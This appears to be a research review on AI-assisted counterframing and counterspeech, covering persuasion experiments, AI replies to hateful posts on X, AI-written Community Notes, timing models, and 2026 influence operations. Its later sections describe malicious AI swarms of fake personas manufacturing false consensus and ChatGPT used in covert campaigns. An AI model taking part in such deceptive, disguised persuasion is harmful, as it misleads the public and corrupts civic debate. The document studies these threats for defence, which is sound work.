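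Now suppose the town's forum has 10,000 posts, of which only 100 use the frame. The detector finds 72 of them but also flags 693 ordinary posts, so about 91% of its flags are wrong. If a topic filter first narrows the posts to the 500 about the mill plan, including all 100 that use the frame, the detector still finds 72 but wrongly flags only 28, so 72% of its flags are right.

The figure of 693 is probably too pessimistic, because a detector would rarely classify a notice about a lost cat as an argument about school capacity. The 28 are harder to avoid, and might include someone who asked what time the hearing starts, or who reported a burst pipe on Mill Road and got an automated argument for apartments in reply.

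### Who decides what deserves an answer

A fact-checker can justify a reply by pointing to a false claim, but the mill post doesn't contain one. Li, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, discuss a similar problem with posts that raise doubts about vaccines without getting any facts wrong. They argue that people may see platform action against such posts as censorship, and that replies from ordinary users are a better answer. People who defend vaccines can still appeal to strong evidence about safety, but in the mill case no study can settle how much a slower commute should count against cheaper rent.

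It therefore matters who runs the system. A group campaigning for the apartments can answer openly as one side of the dispute, as it would at a public meeting. The town council has a weaker case for using public money to argue with residents who criticize its plan. The forum's owner takes a side by answering only the opponents, even if every reply is true.

The owner could instead answer every one-sided post with the best case for the other side. But even then, the replies can be lopsided if the detector recognizes one side's frames more easily. Suppose 100 posts oppose the plan because of crowding and 100 support it as fair to people who can't afford to live in the town. If the detector finds 72% of the crowding posts and 40% of the fairness posts, opponents get 72 replies and supporters get 40. The weak results for fairness in the Portuguese test make a gap like this plausible.

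Someone also has to decide what the two sides are. A resident who would accept 120 apartments but not 240 might object to getting either side's reply. Publishing the codebook, the rule for replying and the error rates for each side would at least let residents see these choices and challenge them. The owner could also show a reply only after residents who usually disagree with each other have approved it, much as X does with its notes on posts.

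Li and colleagues would let individuals decide which posts deserve a reply and use AI only to help them write it. They worry that counterspeech will lose much of its moral and civic force if AI replaces human voices. Nobody would decide on behalf of the whole town, although the side with more motivated volunteers will still post more replies.

### Rebutting the argument or changing the subject

To answer the mill post, the campaign for the apartments could rebut its argument directly by pointing out that the developer must pay for four new classrooms before anyone moves in. Or it could raise a different consideration, such as the fact that a third of the school's teachers can't afford to live in the town. (Both facts are invented.) The political scientist William Riker called the first strategy rhetoric and the second heresthetic.

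Körösényi, Patkós and colleagues (2021), in *The potentials of heresthetic and rhetoric in an open framing situation*, point out that the two strategies aren't always both available. In the rally example, hardly anyone would argue for a ban in the name of free speech, so an opponent of the rally has to raise another issue, such as safety. They call this a trade-off situation. In an open situation, each side can make a sensible argument on either ground. The mill plan is open, since supporters can also argue that apartments near jobs would shorten some people's drive to work.

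They compared the strategies in a July 2020 survey experiment that asked 2,000 Hungarians about expanding the country's nuclear power plant at Paks. The environmental argument for expansion was that it would replace polluting coal plants, and the one against was the risk of accidents and waste. The independence argument for expansion was that Hungary would need less foreign oil and gas, and the one against was that the plant itself needs imported materials. Participants read one argument, two opposing arguments or none, and then rated their support for expansion on a 7-point scale.

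| First argument | Reply on the same ground | Reply on the other ground |
|---|---|---|
| For expansion, environment | Moved opinion 0.81 points | Moved opinion 0.38 points |
| Against expansion, environment | No clear effect | Clear effect |
| For expansion, independence | Clear effect | Clear effect, apparently larger |
| Against expansion, independence | No clear effect | No clear effect |

*Each reply's effect compared with people who read only the first argument.*

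Neither strategy won consistently. The strength of the individual arguments explains the results better than the choice of strategy. Only the environmental argument against expansion and the independence argument for it shifted opinion when read on their own. In each of the first three rows, the more successful reply used one of these two. The last row is an exception, because the independence argument had no clear effect as a reply there.

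Party loyalty mattered more than either strategy. Opposition voters responded only to arguments against expansion, and government voters only to arguments for it. Among opposition voters who had read the environmental case for expansion, either reply lowered support by about a point, but the same replies had no effect on government voters. Reading both sides therefore widened the gap between the camps. A system judged only by the town's average could miss this division. The estimates for party groups are rough, though, because each combination of arguments had only about 150 readers before they were divided by party. The experiment also can't show how either strategy works after a delay, because people read the two arguments one right after the other.

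For the mill post, the campaign would do better to test both replies on some residents than to follow a general rule. If the developer weren't paying for classrooms, a rebuttal about the school might not be possible. Changing the subject also avoids drawing more attention to crowding. Li and colleagues suggest that answering a personal story with statistics can seem dismissive, so a parent who describes a child's winter in a trailer may need a different reply from someone who only gives the number of trailers.

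### Writing the reply

The system could write one reply for everyone or adapt it to each reader. Argyle and colleagues compared these approaches in two preregistered experiments, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and the other with 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their own political and social views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's initial position. Some people read a generic message, some read one tailored to their background and beliefs, and others had a six-turn conversation in which the model either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, which encourages people to find their own reasons to change.

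The AI generally moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Tailored messages and conversations had no clear advantage over the generic message, although the experiments could have detected a difference of about 2 points. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest approach and had no clear effect on views about immigration. The core arguments were much the same in every version, so tailoring mostly changed their presentation. Choosing a different argument for each reader might help more.

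A generic reply to the mill post wouldn't require the campaign to collect personal information about residents, and someone who knows the plan could check one text instead of hundreds of versions. But even a successful reply may not improve relations between neighbors. In the immigration experiment, people who moved toward the other side's position generally didn't come to see its supporters as more reasonable.

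A reply also has to get read by people who expect to dislike it. In *Using Generative AI to Increase Skeptics' Engagement with Climate Science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025) had the open model Llama 3 rewrite climate headlines so they wouldn't contradict the beliefs of someone who thinks climate change isn't happening. For example, "Aircraft Turbulence is Worsening with Climate Change. Studying Birds Could Help" became "Birds May Hold the Key to Predicting Turbulent Skies". About 2,000 Americans saw either the original or the rewritten headlines in a simulated social media feed.

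Skeptics upvoted the rewritten headlines 11 percentage points more often and bookmarked them 7 points more often. The bookmarking difference was not statistically significant among skeptics alone, but across the whole sample, rewriting affected both measures significantly more for skeptics than for believers. Each participant then read one of the climate articles they had bookmarked. Beliefs moved toward the scientific consensus by 0.8 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale, whichever kind of headline had led people to the article. There was some evidence that skeptics more often regretted choosing an article when its headline had been softer than its contents.

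The bird headline attracts skeptics partly by leaving out climate change. People who click will find it in the article, but those who scroll past won't see it. The same would happen if the campaign turned its case for apartments into a neutral headline such as "What the mill plan means for Mill Road". The point of a short counterframe usually has to be in the text people see without clicking.

More elaborate systems revise each reply many times. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote replies to pro-Russian narratives about the war in Ukraine. These narratives mix hate speech and misinformation. Eighteen simulated pro-Russian users of X scored and criticized each reply, and another model used their comments to improve the instructions for the next attempt. This cycle ran for up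 to 25 rounds.

In a pilot, five political science students compared 390 replies in pairs. They rated repetition in an emotional style the most persuasive, and card stacking in a metaphorical style the most likely to be shared. Card stacking is a propaganda technique that presents only the evidence for one side, so a system that aims for shares could learn to produce the kind of slant it was built to answer.

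The two most consistent students later compared replies from the revision process. At first they agreed with the simulated users only on persuasiveness, and only when the difference in scores was large. Many replies had bad grammar, incoherent metaphors or misplaced emojis. After the researchers added instructions to fix these faults, the students preferred replies from the refined instructions in 81% to 84% of comparisons. Some of that preference may reflect cleaner writing.

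Only simulated users judged whether the replies weakened the original narratives. On a 100-point scale, they rated the narratives' persuasiveness at an average of 91 without a reply, 57 with an ordinary AI reply and 50 with a refined one. The 41-point fall is far larger than the 2.5 to 4 percentage points by which AI messages moved real people's attitudes in experiments by Argyle and colleagues, although the two studies measured different things. The researchers didn't check the replies' factual claims. They withheld the refined instructions and the full list of rhetorical techniques because the same process could make harmful messages more persuasive.

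Li and colleagues kept people in charge of the writing and had 550 of them answer vaccine-skeptical posts, either alone or with one of three AI writing tools. People with AI help rated their own replies as more effective, at about 6.0 to 6.2 on a 7-point scale versus 5.7 for people who wrote alone. But they thought the tone sounded less like their own, and they were no more willing to post the replies. These ratings don't show whether the replies would have persuaded anyone else.

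### Checking the reply

Asking a model to check its own work isn't enough. Bago and colleagues had Llama 3 keep rewriting each climate headline until it judged the result not misleading. They started with 58 rewritten headlines and dropped 11 that failed a test with skeptics. A professional fact-checker, applying a deliberately high standard, then rejected 19 of the remaining 47 (40%) as not accurate or relevant enough.

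A second model can catch some errors. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, used one model to reword almost 192,000 factual claims in five styles and another to check that each version still made the same claim. The second model rejected about 8% of the rewrites. This method suits equivalence frames, which put the same fact in different words. De Lima and colleagues left out moral and political frames because these usually add something to the original claim. A reply to the mill post is meant to add something, so the checker has to compare it with the housing plan. It might find that a draft promising four classrooms omits a clause letting the developer pay a smaller fee instead.

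Surveying residents about their reactions to every draft would be slow and expensive, so a model that simulates those reactions is a tempting substitute. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) compared simulated readers with real ones. An OpenAI model rewrote ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel, to make them more acceptable to conservatives. In the first experiment, the model only replaced emotional words with milder ones, so that an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became "criticism". In the second, it could also change how the headline presented the issue.

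The researchers showed the headlines to 176 conservatives in each experiment. They also gave the model each person's demographic details and questionnaire scores and had it answer in that person's place.

| Rating by conservatives | Milder words: people | Milder words: simulated | Reframed: people | Reframed: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.34 | −0.96 |
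| Trustworthiness | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

*Change in points on 7-point scales compared with the original headlines.*

Milder words had no significant effect on real conservatives, but simulated conservatives responded on every measure. The researchers repeated the first simulation with five other models, including GPT-5, and got the same false positives. Reframing did work on real conservatives, although less well than the simulation predicted. However, when other conservatives compared the reframed headlines with the originals, they judged that a factual claim had changed in 38% of their comparisons.

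The models also wrongly predicted who would respond. Three of the six predicted that reframing would backfire among liberals, but the 172 liberals in the second experiment found the reframed headlines slightly more trustworthy than the originals. All six predicted stronger effects on people with a strong political identity, but the researchers found no such difference among real participants.

The simulated readers did correctly rank reframing ahead of milder wording. That could be luck, since there were only two kinds of rewrite to compare, but it suggests simulation may be more useful for choosing between drafts than for predicting how well one will work. The campaign for the apartments could use simulated readers to narrow ten drafts to two, then show those two to randomly chosen residents. It would also need a group that reads the mill post without a reply, to learn whether either draft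 changes anyone's mind.

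## Field trials of automated replies and notes

A reply that works on paid volunteers may not work on people who never asked to read it. Researchers have tested automated counter-messages on X, both as direct replies to hateful posts and as notes attached to misleading ones. Neither is counterframing in the strict sense, but the trials show what can happen to machine-written messages on a live platform.

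### Replying to people who post hate

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested AI replies on 2,664 X users who had posted something hateful. They found the posts by keyword, checked them by hand, and randomly assigned each user to receive one of four kinds of reply or none.

Some users got a fixed message that was not tailored to their post. Others got a reply that Llama-3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote in response to their post. Both kinds of reply either asked for empathy with the people under attack or warned that hateful posts can have consequences for the person who writes them. All the replies came from accounts designed to look like those of ordinary users.

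Over the next two weeks, the researchers recorded whether each author deleted the post and how many further hateful posts they wrote. They also used software to compare the toxicity of each author's posts before and after the reply.

| Reply | Authors who deleted the post | Later hateful posts | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Fixed, empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
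| Fixed, warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| AI, empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| AI, warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

*Averages before adjusting for differences between users.*

After adjustment, only the fixed warning significantly improved behavior, reducing later hateful posts by 1.03 per person compared with no reply. People who got the AI warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than people who got the fixed one. Compared with no reply, the AI's appeal to empathy made people 2.89 percentage points less likely to delete their post. It also left their later posts 2.80 points more toxic than the fixed appeal did.

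Of these results, only the lower deletion rate is a backfire, because those authors deleted less often than the ones who got no reply. The AI warning failed but did not backfire, since the people who received it posted about as much hate as the control group. The fixed appeal to empathy lowered deletions by 2.62 points, almost as much as the AI one, though the effect was just short of statistical significance. The appeal itself may therefore have caused the drop.

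The evidence of harm is weak. The main analysis compared four replies with no reply, and two AI replies with their fixed versions, on three outcomes each, which makes 18 tests. If the replies had no effect, about one test would be significant by chance. Four were, with *p*-values from 0.022 to 0.048, but none would remain significant after a standard correction for 18 tests. The AI empathy group also wrote slightly fewer hateful posts than the control group even as its toxicity score rose, which is hard to reconcile with a general backlash. The safer conclusion is that the AI replies had no detectable benefit.

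Bär and colleagues suggest that users may have recognized the AI and felt deceived. Their survey of 500 people gives little support to this explanation in the case of warnings, because participants were about equally likely to identify AI-written and human-written ones. The experiment also can't separate the effect of AI authorship from that of tailoring, since nobody received a tailored reply written by a person or a fixed one written by AI.

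### Whether more context helps

A study from the University of Pisa and Italy's National Research Council seems to point the other way. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had versions of Llama-2 13B reply to 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. Almost 4,800 people then rated replies from seven versions. The best version was given earlier messages in the thread and ten of the commenter's previous posts. Raters who saw only the comment and the reply judged its replies more suitable than those from a version given only the toxic comment, and more likely to persuade the commenter to be civil.

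The two studies use "generic" differently. The Munich team's generic replies ignored the post, and its contextualized replies responded to it. The Italian team's generic baseline was a reply that responded only to the post. Both findings could be right, because the AI replies that failed on X resemble the Italian team's baseline, and nobody sent that team's improved version to real users.

The most important difference is probably what the studies measured. Bär and colleagues recorded what the posts' authors did, while Cima and colleagues asked onlookers to predict how someone else would react. A reply can seem reasonable to an onlooker and still annoy the person it addresses. The onlookers also agreed little about which replies were better.

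The difference in audience is harder to assess because neither study measured whether replies changed the views or behavior of people reading along. Cima and colleagues did ask raters whether a reply would steer the wider conversation back to civility, but the best version had no significant advantage among raters who saw only the comment and the reply.

The choice of model is a less likely explanation, since the Munich team used the newer and larger one. The team also tried GPT-4 and saw no qualitative difference in the replies. A 2026 model might do better, but extra training can make replies worse. One of the Italian team's versions, trained further on counterspeech and Reddit conversations, made no recognizable attempt at moderation in 90.6% of its replies, and 8.6% of its replies were toxic. It still ranked among the best on automatic text measures, so a developer who relied on those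 measures could have chosen it.

### How an AI-written note reaches a post

Community Notes are aimed at a post's readers more than its author. Volunteers have written them since 2021, and X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the process in detail in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. All six work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, and their paper evaluates the company's own Community Writer, the largest AI writer. Li and Bakker (2026) built a separate writer at MIT and ran it for three months, as they report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They have also published research with X staff.

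X's users can request a note on a post or ask X's chatbot, Grok, whether it is true. X sorts these posts into four feeds. The smallest contains about 430 posts a day that several users have asked about. The largest contains about 24,400 a day, and one question to Grok can be enough for a post to be included. The median post is 10.1 hours old when it appears in the smallest feed and 3.1 hours old in the largest. New AI writers must pass automated checks on 50 trial notes, and they gain access to larger feeds and higher daily limits if raters like their notes.

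The AI writer then looks for evidence. In Li and Bakker's system, a Grok model searched the web and X, and GPT-5-mini decided whether the post needed a note. It rejected 29.0% of posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and 6.9% for lack of evidence. For the rest, it wrote a short note with links to sources, and automated checks screened the note for broken links, excessive length and opinionated wording. The Community Writer also predicts which posts will get a visible note, and withdraws its own notes if early ratings are poor.

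Human volunteers rate every note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X doesn't simply average these ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, a Harvard study of how X selects notes, gives the main model as

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here μ is the overall baseline and *i*ᵤ is how generous a rater usually is. *f*ᵤ is the rater's position on a scale that roughly tracks left and right, and *f*ₙ is how much the note appeals to one end of that scale. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness score, which normally has to reach 0.40 before X shows the note.

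In an example with invented numbers, raters on the left have *f*ᵤ = −1, raters on the right have *f*ᵤ = +1, and both would give an ordinary note 0.4. If a note averages 0.9 from the left and 0.1 from the right, the model sets *f*ₙ at −0.4 and *i*ₙ at only 0.1. The note fails even if nine of its ten raters are on the left, which would make its simple average 0.82. A note that averages 0.85 from each side has *f*ₙ = 0 and *i*ₙ = 0.45, which is high enough to pass.

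That second note also needs plenty of ratings, because the model pulls scores toward zero when there are few:

*i*ₙ = *r* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97)

In this formula, *k* is the number of ratings and *r* is how far they exceed, on average, what the rest of the model predicts. With *r* = 0.45, the score doesn't reach 0.40 until the note has 72 ratings. (In late 2025, X added another model that can approve notes with fewer.)

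X showed only 10.7% of the notes that people and AI systems wrote between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256). Laprevotte also examined 529,847 notes that failed only because of their helpfulness score, and found that about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. In Laprevotte's tests, a single established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, so someone running a framing campaign could try to vote down notes that respond to it.

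### AI and human writers compared

AI's share of notes has grown quickly. The think tank R Street analyzed X's public data in *AI Writers on Community Notes* and found that AI wrote 7.4% of notes between September 2025 and March 2026. By June 2026, the Community Writer alone was writing 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, according to Miller and colleagues. In an outside count, the news outlet Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

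People still write notes on posts that AI writers don't cover. In June, 30% of the posts with a visible note had no note proposed by AI, and 42% had none proposed by a person. X showed 86.0% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier, so AI writers seem to have added to the supply and not just replaced volunteers.

AI notes succeed more often in some comparisons but not in others. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026), a University of Washington study, provides a third set of figures.

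| Study | AI notes that X showed | Human notes that X showed |
|---|---|---|
| R Street, all notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues, all notes, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker, one AI writer and human notes on the same set of posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The higher AI figures in the first two rows don't prove that AI writes better notes, because AI writers work from posts that users have already questioned and can skip the unpromising ones, while people write about whatever they like. When Li and Bakker compared notes on the same set of posts, human notes did better, but they also usually came first. On posts with both kinds, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI note. Human notes had a median of 51 ratings and AI notes had 22, which matters because the system penalizes notes with few ratings.

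Individual ratings give a fairer comparison. Li and Bakker estimate that, on a 0-to-1 scale, neutral raters scored AI notes 0.098 higher than human ones, left-leaning raters 0.095 higher, and right-leaning raters only 0.012 higher. When they used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores than human notes, but the share that would have qualified for display did not differ significantly.

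AI notes aren't always slower. The Community Writer, which has access to the largest feed, proposed its note first on 60% of the posts where another writer also proposed one, not counting notes it later deleted. After submission, AI and human notes take about the same time to reach a verdict. R Street found a median of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones.

Combining AI and human writers has worked less well so far. Since February 2026, X has also had Grok draft "collaborative notes" and revise them using volunteers' suggestions. The revisions generally improved the notes, but X showed only 1.8% of the notes. A shortage of ratings is one likely reason, since the median note had just five raters across all its versions.

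### How much happens before the note appears

A visible note reduces a post's spread. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) compared posts that got a visible note with similar posts that didn't, using data from October 2022 to June 2024. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023 and estimated what would have happened without a note by averaging posts with similar histories whose proposed notes X never showed. Both teams work at universities, and the data in both studies predate AI note writers.

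| Outcome | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts (Chuai and colleagues) | 61.2% | 14.9% |
| Reposts (Slaughter and colleagues) | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes (Slaughter and colleagues) | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Views (Slaughter and colleagues) | 13.5% | 5.5% |

The gap between the columns shows how late the notes were. If a note cuts later views by 13.5% but total views by only 5.5%, then about 59% of the views the post would have had without the note came before it appeared (1 − 5.5/13.5). The same calculation gives about 75% for reposts. Early viewers would learn of the note only if they returned to the post or heard about it some other way. X showed a note on only 16.9% of the posts for which someone had proposed one.

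Chuai and colleagues found that notes became visible a median of 18.1 hours after the post. On average, posts with notes took 6.25 hours to receive half the reposts they got in their first 36 hours. The researchers estimate that showing every note two hours after the post would have cut total reposts by 52.3%.

AI writers have probably shortened the delay, but not to two hours. A post typically takes 3 to 10 hours to reach one of the AI feeds, and a note then takes about 6 hours to get a verdict. A typical AI note might therefore appear after 9 to 16 hours, though this estimate is rough because it adds medians from different sets of posts. Faster writing doesn't shorten the wait for users to question a post or for volunteers to rate the note. Laprevotte tested a rule that publishes a note once its ratings are stronger than those of at least five notes that X had already shown. The rule would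 have made 35,945 more notes visible, but for notes that X's existing system also showed, the median time saved was only 0.9 hours.

Fewer reposts don't necessarily mean that readers changed their minds, so the evidence on belief comes from other studies. *Trust the crowd*, which tested claims about homelessness, found that crowdsourced fact-checks reduced confidence in misinformation as effectively as expert ones. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* cites earlier research in which notes reduced people's belief in false content and their intentions to share it.

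Notes raise the odds that an author deletes a misleading post by 94.3%, according to Chuai and colleagues. But *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no clear change in what authors posted afterward. A public counter-message can therefore limit a post's spread without improving its author's later behavior. The Munich experiment measured only authors, so it may have missed any benefit its replies had for readers.

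### Why a counterframe would struggle as a note

Community Notes are well suited to countering frames that mislead by omission. AI writers labeled 80.3% of the posts they wrote notes on as missing important context, compared with 59.5% for human writers. A note under the vaccine headline described earlier could have said that one event following another doesn't show that the first caused the second.

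The post about apartments on the old mill site is a harder case. A note saying that the developer must pay for four new classrooms adds a relevant fact about crowding, and some opponents of the plan might find it helpful. A note saying that a third of the school's teachers can't afford to live in the town could be just as true, but opponents would probably see it as an argument for the other side. If only supporters rated it highly, the model would attribute their approval to the note's slant, and X wouldn't show it, because the rule that blocks one-sided propaganda also applies to one-sided counterframes.

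An AI writer might not propose a note on the mill post, because the post's factual claims are all true. When AI writers do answer such posts, raters often object. In Li and Bakker's study, raters gave "not needed" as a reason in 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes and 25.7% of critical ratings of human notes. They often made this complaint when an AI note treated a joke, satire or a personal opinion as a factual claim. A similar preference for facts appears in the collaborative notes, where De and colleagues found that Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticized a note's sources but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgment.

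Agreement is harder to reach on political subjects. R Street found that X showed 5.7% of human-written political notes, compared with 8.9% of all human-written notes. For AI-written notes, the figures were 15.8% and 18.0%. The smaller drop could mean that AI is better than people at writing about politics in a way both sides accept, or that AI writers choose political posts with plain factual errors. Chuai and colleagues found that when notes do appear, they reduce reposts less for political posts than for posts on other topics.

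A platform that wanted to show counterframes could instead ask raters whether a note states the opposing case accurately and fairly. Residents could agree on that and still disagree about the apartments. But they might also vote to hide a good argument against their own position, so the platform would have to test whether people with opposing views approve each other's best arguments.

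## Whether the side that frames first has a structural advantage

Some people who see a frame never see a reply to it. The advantage this gives the side that frames first depends on how many people miss the reply, how well it works on those who see it, and how late it arrives. A simple model shows how these three factors combine.

### Reach and strength

Suppose a frame shifts the opinion of everyone who sees it by *F* points. A share *q* of those people also see the counterframe, which removes a fraction *k* of their shift. The average shift left among everyone who saw the frame is

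*R* = *F* × (1 − *qk*)

In the town, the reply restores 7 of the 10 points lost, so *k* is 0.7. If only a fifth of the story's readers see the reply, the average remaining loss is 8.6 points, and it would still be 8 points if the reply restored all 10 for those who saw it.

| Share who see the reply | *k* = 0.7 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.6 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
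| 80% | 4.4 | 2.0 | −1.3 |

*Average points left from a 10-point frame. A negative figure means that opinion has overshot.*

The last column comes from the conspiracy experiments, in which one chatbot raised belief by 13.6 points and another then lowered it by 19.2. A reply that strong would cancel the average shift if it reached 71% of the audience. But the people it reached would end about 4 points past their starting point in the opposite direction, and the other 29% would keep the whole 10-point shift.

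Many replies will be weaker. In the health care experiment, the final articles more than reversed the effect of the cost frame when participants had read nothing else on the subject (*k* was about 1.3), but undid only about a fifth of it when participants had chosen what to read.

Improving a reply accomplishes little when few people see it. At a reach of 20%, doubling *k* from 0.7 to 1.4 lowers the residual by 1.4 points, while keeping *k* at 0.7 and raising the reach from 20% to 80% lowers it by 4.2 points. Language models have made good replies easy to write, but better writing alone doesn't put a reply in front of more people.

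### Opinions fade slowly, but audiences leave quickly

Suppose the shift fades to zero with a half-life of *h* days. Adding up the shift over all the days that follow gives *F* × *h* / ln 2. For a 10-point frame with a ten-day half-life, the total is 144 point-days, and half of them have passed by day 10. A reply on day *d* that permanently removes its share of what remains prevents this fraction of the total:

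*qk* × (½)^(*d*/*h*)

An immediate, perfect reply that reaches a fifth of the audience prevents 20% of the total effect. The same reply ten days later, after one half-life, prevents 10%. Each half-life of delay therefore reduces the reply's benefit as much as halving its audience would.

A 12-hour delay reduces the total by only about 3%, because opinions take days to fade. The audience for a post disappears much faster. On X, more than half of a post's views came before a note appeared. A reply posted the same evening therefore misses most of its potential readers, although it would help them almost as much as an immediate one. A platform could recover much of this loss by notifying everyone who had seen the post, but an outside group can't because it doesn't know who they are.

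The calculations assume that every reader moves by the same amount and that the reply reaches readers at random. But the readers a frame moves most may be the least likely to see a reply. Suppose half the readers move by 16 points and half by 4, which still averages 10. If a perfect reply reaches 5% of the strongly moved readers and 35% of the others, it still reaches 20% of readers overall, but the average remaining shift is 8.9 points instead of 8.

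The delay formula also assumes that the shift fades to nothing. But about half the effect of the newspaper opinion pieces seemed to be permanent. A late reply can still remove a permanent shift, so delay would do less harm in that case. If the reply's effect wears off faster than the frame's, though, part of the shift will return.

These formulas apply equally to honest and dishonest framing. If a health agency publishes first, a rumor that contradicts it faces the same problems of reach and delay that a correction faces when the rumor comes first. Attackers have a structural advantage only if they usually publish first, or if their frames reach more people or are harder to undo.

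### What attackers can choose

An attacker can prepare for months and publish when a reply will be least useful. Suppose the town votes on the rally. If a frame's effect halves every ten days, a 10-point frame published 30 days before the vote has faded to about 1.3 points by voting day, while one published two days before still has an effect of 8.7 points. The late frame also leaves the defender only two days to reach the people who read it. An attacker can also choose a subject on which few people have firm views and a negative frame is available, since negative frames are harder to reverse.

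*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could add to these advantages. It defines a swarm as a group of AI agents with lasting identities and memories that work toward a shared goal, vary what they write and adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision. One operator could run thousands of personas, find the communities most open to a message and keep testing new versions of it.

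Schroeder and colleagues are especially worried about false consensus, because people who see the same opinion from many apparently unconnected accounts may conclude that most people hold it. The evidence for this advantage is incomplete. In an experiment described earlier, three people paraphrasing a headline made it no more believable than one person repeating it, but the researchers didn't test whether readers came to think the view was popular. Schroeder and colleagues also present much of their account as a projection and say the harms depend on how platforms are designed and governed.

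They also give two reasons why well-meaning groups can't simply run their own swarms. Social media often rewards outrage, fear and group loyalty over calm or nuanced messages, and an honest group can't use fake identities or exploit people's emotions. They would allow AI-written replies only with clear labels, independent oversight and verified evidence of manipulation, and would favor precision over volume. These conditions are sensible, but verifying manipulation delays the replies, and restraint means they reach fewer people.

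Posting many frames at once helps an attacker less than posting many false claims. If someone opposing a rally invents injuries at the last one, each invented injury needs its own rebuttal. But one strong argument for free speech can offset worries about disorder, noise and cost together, because people weigh each worry against it. A long list of accurate facts is harder to answer, since the reply may need a similar number of facts.

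The test of a truth constraint on conspiracy theories showed that attackers benefit most from being free to lie when the facts favor the defender. In a dispute over how to weigh free speech against safety, an attacker may gain more from lying about who is speaking than from lying about the facts.

### Influence operations in 2026

The operations OpenAI exposed in 2026 were less sophisticated than these imagined swarms. The one closest to framing is the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, which OpenAI described in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Accounts that probably originated in China used ChatGPT to write comments and make images claiming that AI data centers were raising electricity prices for average families.

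The effect on household bills is a reasonable concern, and people with no connection to China might raise it too. OpenAI calls the debate legitimate. A counterframe could stress the benefits data centers bring to a region, while a warning could reveal who wrote the comments. The warning would not address the concern of a resident who had reached the same view without reading the comments.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. The institute's website contained copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that made Russia look good, but the campaign seems to have reached relatively small audiences.

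OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more operations in October. The Iranian one used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The Russian one, which OpenAI calls "Dark Clark", ran a fake research center in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The center's local staff apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

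OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category 5, its first case at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The rating, on a six-point scale, measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) points out that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report of this kind scored above 2.

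AI-written persuasion doesn't seem to explain Dark Clark's higher rating, though. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and the unwitting staff seem to have produced much of the center's published research themselves. The rating also measures spread, and a story can spread widely without changing anyone's opinion. Some of the evidence of success comes from the operators' own claims to their superior, whom they had reason to impress.

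### Attackers need an audience too

The residual *R* is an average among people who saw the frame. If only a share *p* of the population saw it, the average shift across the population is

*p* × *F* × (1 − *qk*)

If a frame shifts its viewers' opinions by 10 points but only 2% of the town sees it, the town's average moves by 0.2 points before anyone replies. Earlier operations had the same problem of narrow reach. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that posted on Twitter during the 2016 American election. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

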